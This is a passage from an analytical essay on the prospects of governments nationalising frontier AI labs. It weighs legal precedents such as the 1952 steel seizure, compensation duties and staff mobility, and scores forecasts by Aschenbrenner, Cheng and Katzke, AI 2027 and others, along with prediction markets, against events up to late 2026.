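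Atomic energy is the closest precedent if AI becomes dangerous enough that officials will not leave it in private hands, but a government monopoly on AI would be harder to enforce. The Atomic Energy Commission could keep track of fissionable material because it was rare and hard to make. Advanced chips are also scarce, but trained models are easily copied files, and many are already freely available.

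### What the steel ruling allows

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons, so a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and in June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

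Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), held that a president's power to seize property must come from Congress or the Constitution, and Black found it in neither. Two laws permitted seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. It called the procedure in one of the laws, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome". Congress had also refused in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes.

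Courts still rely on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who described three situations:

1. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events.
3. When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

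The ruling therefore restricts presidents far more than it restricts the state. Jackson supposed nobody would doubt that Congress "can take over war supply as a Government enterprise", and Congress could pass a law for AI like the one it passed for atomic energy. One of the laws he cited, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force and lets the president seize a plant that fails to fill a compulsory defence order. Congress wrote the act with factories in mind, but a lab that defied such an order might be easier to seize than one that declined a contract.

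### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In the steel case Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress could authorise a seizure, because only Congress could raise the money to pay for one. The Atomic Energy Act provided for compensation in several places, but the amount owed was manageable because the government had built most of the plants itself.

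An AI lab would cost far more. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies through what he called a one-time tax. Half of OpenAI alone was worth $426 billion at its March valuation, more than nine times what the Pentagon wants for its own AI computers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking the shares without payment would be unconstitutional even if called a tax, because otherwise a government could seize a house and call that a tax too. The argument is strong, particularly because Sanders wanted control as well as revenue, but no court has ruled on such a plan.

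Ordering a lab to hand over its model could also be expensive, because the government might have to compensate the lab. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that labs protect their models mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property in 1984. However, Musser is writing about rules that force companies to publish information, and the few relevant cases leave the law uncertain. In some emergencies, the government may not have to pay.

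The Volokh Conspiracy accepts that pressure and subsidies, such as those the Trump administration used to acquire shares, are less clearly unconstitutional than confiscation. The duty to compensate owners therefore discourages hard nationalisation but does not affect much of soft nationalisation.

### Staff who can leave

Even a lawful and fully compensated takeover would not oblige researchers to stay. The blogger jhallard, who worked at a frontier lab, points out that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that many leading researchers are already rich. In the blogger's invented scenario, work slows before anyone resigns. People stop working late and document every decision to protect themselves, and a model the government demanded takes twice as long to deliver. A few senior researchers then leave, and their teams need reorganising.

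Historical cases suggest that this limit is real but governments can work around it. When British staff left Iran's main refinery in 1951, production collapsed, though a boycott of Iranian oil also caused much of the damage. After the Second World War, many scientists left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and scientists campaigned over who should control atomic energy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an earlier bill would have given the military oversight of nuclear policy. Congress instead chose a civilian commission, and the University of California continued to run Los Alamos under contract, so researchers could work for a university while the government owned the laboratory.

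Researchers' bargaining power may not last. jhallard expects labs to depend on fewer people as they automate their research, and thinks a government can pressure 15 executives much more easily than 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government that waits might therefore gain control with much less difficulty.

### Thierer's case, and the reply from atomic energy

Adam Thierer uses history to argue against state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who led the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected established airlines from competition, and helped to abolish it. Thierer describes a similar history in telephones and broadcasting,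 where licences and price controls sheltered monopolies, and contrasts it with the freedom that let internet companies experiment. He also fears that officials with power over AI companies would use that power to influence the models' output.

The airlines were private companies, so this evidence is relevant to soft nationalisation as well as state ownership. Thierer adds a more recent example, in which the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials might similarly tell an AI lab which products to keep.

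The strongest reply is that the American government built the atomic bomb in about three years, starting from laboratory physics, when no private company would have paid for the work. Government laboratories and the navy then developed much of the reactor technology that private electricity companies later used. Schneier on Security cites nuclear power and spaceflight as evidence that public agencies could run today's AI labs. The internet, Thierer's own example, also began with a network that the Pentagon funded.

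The Manhattan Project shows that a government can lead at the frontier of a technology. It is weaker evidence that a government could take over several successful private labs and keep them at the frontier. The project had one customer and a goal that a single test could confirm, whereas AI labs serve millions of customers who want different things.

### Why chosen examples cannot settle the question

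Supporters and opponents of nationalising AI both cite the Atomic Energy Commission as evidence. An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop calls it a warning against nationalisation because it prioritised weapons over electricity that could eventually have been almost free. But private companies have owned reactors since the 1950s, and nuclear electricity has never become nearly free. The Commission did succeed at making weapons, so judgments of it depend on which of its aims a writer considers.

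Historical comparisons also depend on which cases are chosen. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* claims that state shareholdings in technology companies reliably lead to stagnation, and discusses Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault. It acknowledges that Airbus, which European governments created, became a successful rival to Boeing. A supporter of public ownership could respond with three successes, but neither list would show how often state ownership works. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* says that each communications revolution has had its own economics, so a rule that suited telephones may not suit AI.

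During the First World War, the American government took control of the railways and the telephone network, then returned both to their owners soon afterwards. An emergency takeover of AI labs might also be temporary, which none of the three main comparisons would suggest.

A better test would take every technology that governments considered strategic and compare the ones they seized with the ones they left alone. Kennedy's study comes closest, because it compares governments that expropriated on a large scale with others that did so selectively. But those governments mostly took foreign companies' mines, banks and plantations, whereas Washington would be taking over American companies whose most valuable assets are their staff and models.

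## Forecasts of nationalisation checked against events

By December 2026 no government had seized a frontier lab. Several prominent forecasts had predicted much closer state control by about then, and how accurate they were depends on their exact wording. Leopold Aschenbrenner is known for predicting an American AI project like the one that built the atomic bomb, but he thought the government would probably not need to own the labs.

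### The 2018 predictions

Neither Hogarth nor Karelov set a deadline. Hogarth expected governments to make much more use of the milder measures on his list, and they have. Britain gave ministers the power to block sales of AI companies in 2021, and China undid Meta's purchase of Manus in 2026. No state has used the ninth measure, nationalisation, on a leading AI lab.

Karelov made a stronger claim, that other countries had "no other option but to go down the same path" as China. The United States is a counterexample, since it has kept its lead in computing power with private labs that compete with one another. Karelov's prediction of "combined national civil military complexes" was more accurate. France's armed forces work closely with Mistral, and Russia has put its generals and its main AI developer on one commission, but Britain and Japan have built nothing comparable.

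Karelov's warning that outsiders would become "AI colonies" is too vague to score. He did not specify how dependent a country must be to count as one, so it is unclear whether the term applies to France, which runs its own models on its own machines but buys American chips.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He compared AI to Covid in early 2020, when American officials did very little until Congress suddenly approved trillions of dollars. He expected four steps:

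1. AI improves until scientists, executives and officials agree that artificial general intelligence is close, with superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) soon to follow.
2. Something frightening happens. AI might help a novice make a bioweapon or hack a critical system by itself, or officials might discover Chinese spies in the labs.
3. Around 2026 or 2027, Washington begins to ask whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AI.
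4. By "late 26/27/28" the project is under way. The labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in because he thought a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese intelligence and no chief executive should command what would amount to a military weapon. He also argued that rival companies would find it hard to slow down together if a model looked unsafe. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies.

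*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) found that most of the technical forecasts it examined were holding up but most of the political ones were not. Labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Little has changed since. The Pentagon wants $46 billion for its own AI computers, which is less than a twentieth of one trillion.

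The second step has partly happened, because Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking for general release. But officials did not respond by bringing the labs into a joint effort. They were already trying to exclude Anthropic from defence work, which Aschenbrenner did not foresee. His main deadline is the end of 2028, so the project could still happen.

### Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalisation

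Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied to Aschenbrenner the same year in *Soft Nationalization*. They thought a single government project unlikely, because the industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. They considered a takeover of Google or Microsoft implausible, and thought that taking only their AI labs would wreck the companies' plans and start a long legal fight. They also thought the government could get what it wanted through less drastic measures. They listed thirteen sets of "policy levers", ranging from reporting rules to the purchase of a whole company, and expected the government to use more of them as its security worries grew.

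Events in 2026 fit this forecast well. The Pentagon imposed its terms on suppliers, the White House set up a channel for early access to models, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, without buying a share in a lab. Two details fit less well. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to choose legally feasible measures, but Judge Lin struck down one of its designations of Anthropic. They also expected the government to avoid holding back American AI research, but its penalties threatened to cost a leading lab billions of dollars in revenue.

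The three scenarios, offered as illustrations and not as predictions, are set in 2027, 2029 and 2035. In the 2029 scenario, the United States falls behind in autonomous weapons because China has tied its AI labs to its arms industry while Washington has mostly left American labs alone. The public record so far shows nearly the opposite, with American frontier labs having closer military ties than Chinese ones.

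One objection to Cheng and Katzke is that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way round the cost and the lawsuits. They answer that politicians would take perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try smaller measures in the meantime. That is plausible if AI advances steadily, but a sudden disaster could alarm politicians much sooner.

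### China's merger in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario AI 2027 with four co-authors in April 2025. They based it partly on war games and called it their best guess, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. It follows two fictional companies, America's OpenBrain and China's DeepCent. Manuel's repost of much of the text on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the chapter most relevant here, "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up".

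In that chapter, China's leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research". AI companies begin sharing information immediately, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent. The state builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips. The leader acts out of fear that China will fall behind, because it has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

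There is no public sign that this merger has begun. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other labs still compete. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese labs earn little from text models at home and rely increasingly on foreign customers. Moving their researchers to a closed state site would put that foreign income at risk.

Beijing may have "woken up" before the scenario's date and without merging its labs, depending on what counts as waking up. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, rejects the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI. It notes that Chinese local governments began piloting projects on general intelligence in 2020, and that Xi urged the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the advantage in AI.

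The scenario's events may also happen later than predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The scenario put the Chinese merger in mid-2026, 15 months after publication. At the slower pace it would take about 23 months, until March 2027. But political events need not follow the pace of technology, and progress may have sped up since. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected slower progress, partly because it thought governments would intervene. A year after the scenario was published, it wrote that many of the predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

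The American half of the scenario has been more accurate. It has the Pentagon quietly begin contracting with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research in late 2026. The actual Pentagon signed agreements with four leading labs in mid-2025, more than a year earlier and in public. In February 2027 of the scenario, an official drafts a memo whose options include full nationalisation, but the president's advisers warn him against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security. The 2026 chapters include nothing like the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic.

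### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review has the advantage of hindsight, since its essay covers events up to the Fable 5 dispute. It expects American control to grow in three stages:

1. **Visibility.** Labs report on their models, large computing clusters and accidents, and officials test the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over training runs, risky releases and who may use a model.
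3. **Operational integration.** Labs do classified development in secure facilities, the military comes to depend on them, and the government allocates some of their computing capacity.

Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. According to the essay, a takeover is unlikely because it would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution.

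Parts of all three stages exist, but they did not arrive in order. American agencies were using Claude in 2024, well before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and first-stage reporting is still largely voluntary. The stages are more useful as a list of kinds of government control than as a timetable. Another of the essay's forecasts was that the Fable 5 dispute would strengthen the case for a formal review process, but in August the White House and the companies were still working on safety measures they had not published.

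Four triggers could push Washington into the third stage or beyond, and five could lead Beijing to consider harder measures.

| Government | Trigger | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A model crosses a recognised danger threshold | Partly: Mythos in hacking |
| Washington | Officials learn of a major advance too late, or cannot test it | No clear public case |
| Washington | The military comes to depend on frontier models | Partly: agencies use them, but can switch supplier |
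| Washington | A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough | Not on the scale described |
| Beijing | An indispensable lab resists state guidance | No: several labs offer similar models |
| Beijing | A major safety or political incident | No clear public case |
| Beijing | War, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten computing power | Partly: American chip controls since 2022 |
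| Beijing | American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on private firms with other priorities | Arguably, with Mythos |
| Beijing | Labs slip out of state control through foreign computers or capital | Partly: firms rent computers abroad, and Manus tried to sell itself |

On a generous reading, more than half of these triggers have at least partly occurred, but neither government has seized a lab. This suggests that each trigger alone is a weak predictor. It does not prove the essay wrong, because the essay gives no probabilities and says only that the triggers "could" matter.

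The essay concludes that China may be further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to "functional state steering". Beijing can already direct companies without owning them, so it gains little by seizing them. The main risk for Beijing is that it gradually stifles the labs, while the main risk for Washington is that it leaves them alone until a crisis and then improvises.

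This judgement fits the ownership records, since state investors hold only about 5 per cent of DeepSeek. It fits military access less well, because the essay finds American labs more involved with their armed forces. The essay also predicted that Beijing would tighten licensing and limit overseas access to models before any expropriation. That prediction gained some support in October, when China proposed restricting the deployment of its most powerful closed models abroad, although the draft leaves online access open to foreigners.

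ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes similar steps in its scenarios. In one, China starts licensing models according to their hacking abilities, and in another it encourages labs to share their best models with selected organisations. Either step would give the state more control without a merger.

### Surveys and prediction markets

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran the most careful survey, a three-hour workshop in 2025. It wanted probabilities, which Cheng and Katzke had deliberately not given. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, IAPS invited 26 people and 11 took part, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They made estimates alone, saw one another's reasoning and data on 35 past technologies, discussed their differences and estimated again.

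The question was about an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. If an American developer builds the first one by the end of 2035, will it come from a government-led project? To count, the government must decide when training starts and stops, and must also receive the finished model. The average answer was 34 per cent, with the forecasters at 28 and the policy experts at 40. The participants divided it as follows:

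- a consortium of labs under government leadership, 14 per cent
- a single private contractor, 9 per cent
- a government laboratory, 4 per cent
- a private lab that the government nationalises partway through, 4 per cent
- a private lab that the government legally compels to do the work, 3 per cent

The 4 per cent for nationalisation excludes a takeover after the model is finished, which two participants thought more likely, and an earlier takeover counts as a government laboratory. The figure is therefore not the overall chance that Washington will nationalise a lab.

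The historical data suggested a higher figure than the participants' initial estimates. Governments had led 78 per cent of the very large projects in the sample, but only 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all five categories of technology equally gave 59 per cent. After seeing these figures, the participants raised their estimates somewhat but mostly kept to their original views. Their uncertainty ranges averaged 11 to 61 per cent. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, and IAPS recommends preparing for both government and private development.

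Prediction platforms host broader questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2025), the chance that Washington would take over an American AI company or project by the end of 2028 was 20 per cent in November 2025. A June 2026 listing shows 23 per cent, so the forecast barely changed during months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On Kalshi, where people trade with real money, the price in April 2026 implied a 40 per cent chance of government operational control before 2030. Traders therefore thought a takeover less likely than not, although Octagon AI, which tracks that market, says they "expect" one.

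| Question | Date and sample | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led project builds the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, if built in the US by the end of 2035 (IAPS) | 2025; 11 participants | 34% |
| US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | November 2025; 82 forecasters | 20% |
| The same question (Metaculus) | June 2026; sample unclear | 23% |
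| US government takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi) | April 2026; 419 contracts traded | 40% |

Kalshi's later deadline does not easily explain why its forecast is higher than Metaculus's. If Metaculus's 23 per cent and Kalshi's 40 per cent were both right, the chance of a takeover in 2029, given none before, would be (40 − 23) / (100 − 23), or about 22 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent a year until then. Traders may expect the risk to rise suddenly, but thin trading is a simpler explanation. The Kalshi price fell nine points on 16 April and recovered two days later for no known reason.

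Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, reported that prediction markets put the chance of Anthropic's supply-chain designation standing at 28 per cent. A court has struck down one of the two designations and the other has survived so far, so even this much narrower question has no clear answer yet.

### The scores

| Forecast | Deadline | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
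| Hogarth: governments use the measures at the bottom of his list much more | None | Happened | They block more foreign takeovers |
| Karelov: countries have no option but China's path | None | Not so far | The United States and its allies found others |
| Karelov: leaders and outsiders build civil-military complexes | None | Partly | France and Russia come closest |
| Karelov: outsiders become "AI colonies" | None | Too vague to judge | He gave no measure of dependence |
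| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project | 2027–28 | Not so far | No merger and no trillions |
| Aschenbrenner: Washington's mood turns "somber" | 2026–27 | Too vague to judge | Nobody can measure it |
| Cheng and Katzke: control grows step by step without ownership | None | Happened | Contract terms, early access and export controls |
| AI 2027: China starts to merge its AI research | Mid-2026 | Not so far | Its labs still compete |
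| AI 2027: the Pentagon contracts with the leading lab | Late 2026 | Happened | It did so in 2025 |
| The Cairo Review: American control grows in three stages | Late 2020s | Partly | Parts of each exist, out of order |
| The Cairo Review: Beijing tightens licences and foreign access before seizing labs | None | Partly | The October export-control draft |

### Elastic definitions

Two of the three forecasts that "happened" have no deadline and cover a wide range of actions. Cheng and Katzke's levers include almost everything a government might do to an AI company, so their forecast could fail only if the US government did very little or went straight to a takeover. AI 2027 made a riskier prediction by forecasting a merger, so the fact that the merger didn't happen on time is more informative.

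Market questions show how much the definition of nationalisation matters. In Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), "soft nationalization" of at least one frontier company stood at 75 per cent, though only three people had answered. Another prediction-market page, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, defines total nationalisation to include cases where most of these hold: all staff become federal employees, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it alone may distribute the products. Its definition of soft nationalisation requires only two of three categories of oversight, and a single measure, such as placing permanent government liaisons inside the company, is enough to meet a category.

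The same events can therefore count for or against a forecast, depending on the definition used. Under the IAPS definition, nothing that happened in 2026 would count as a government-led project. The Fable 5 directive interrupted the use of a finished model, and the Pentagon bought access to models without deciding when labs trained them. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing is loose enough that the labs' military contracts arguably already satisfy it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* goes further by treating Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with private partners, as a step towards Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project. If a private building programme counts as progress towards a state project, it is hard to see what would count against the forecast.

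Even an unmistakable takeover might not support Karelov's prediction. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American left to expropriate the AI companies because he considers them dangerous and objects to how deeply they are embedding themselves in the security state. If Congress did this, it would meet every definition of nationalisation, but the motive would be almost the opposite of the military pooling that Karelov predicted.

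### Forecasts that may encourage what they predict

Beijing can also read forecasts of a secret American superintelligence project. IAPS warns that overconfident claims about such a project could lead other countries to start their own. In the assurance game described earlier, a forecast could be enough to make both leaders act if they both believed it.

The Cairo Review warns of the same danger in comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. If Chinese officials assume that American labs and the government already work together, they may take a chief executive's nuclear metaphor as a sign of government policy. The appointment of a former director of the National Security Agency to OpenAI's board makes that interpretation more likely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has rejected the nuclear comparison, pointing out that people use his chips for video games and medical imaging. His objection is fair,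 though he has a commercial interest in making it.

Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also called the project the only sane option and urged the government to start early. In November 2024, a few months after his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The timing alone does not show that he influenced the commission.

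There is little evidence so far that these forecasts are bringing about what they predict. Congress has not funded the project, and China has not merged its labs. The Chinese projects on general intelligence that the Jamestown Foundation describes began in 2020, four years before Aschenbrenner wrote. Forecasts can also discourage nationalisation, since an official who has read that a takeover could destroy what makes the labs valuable may be slower to propose one.
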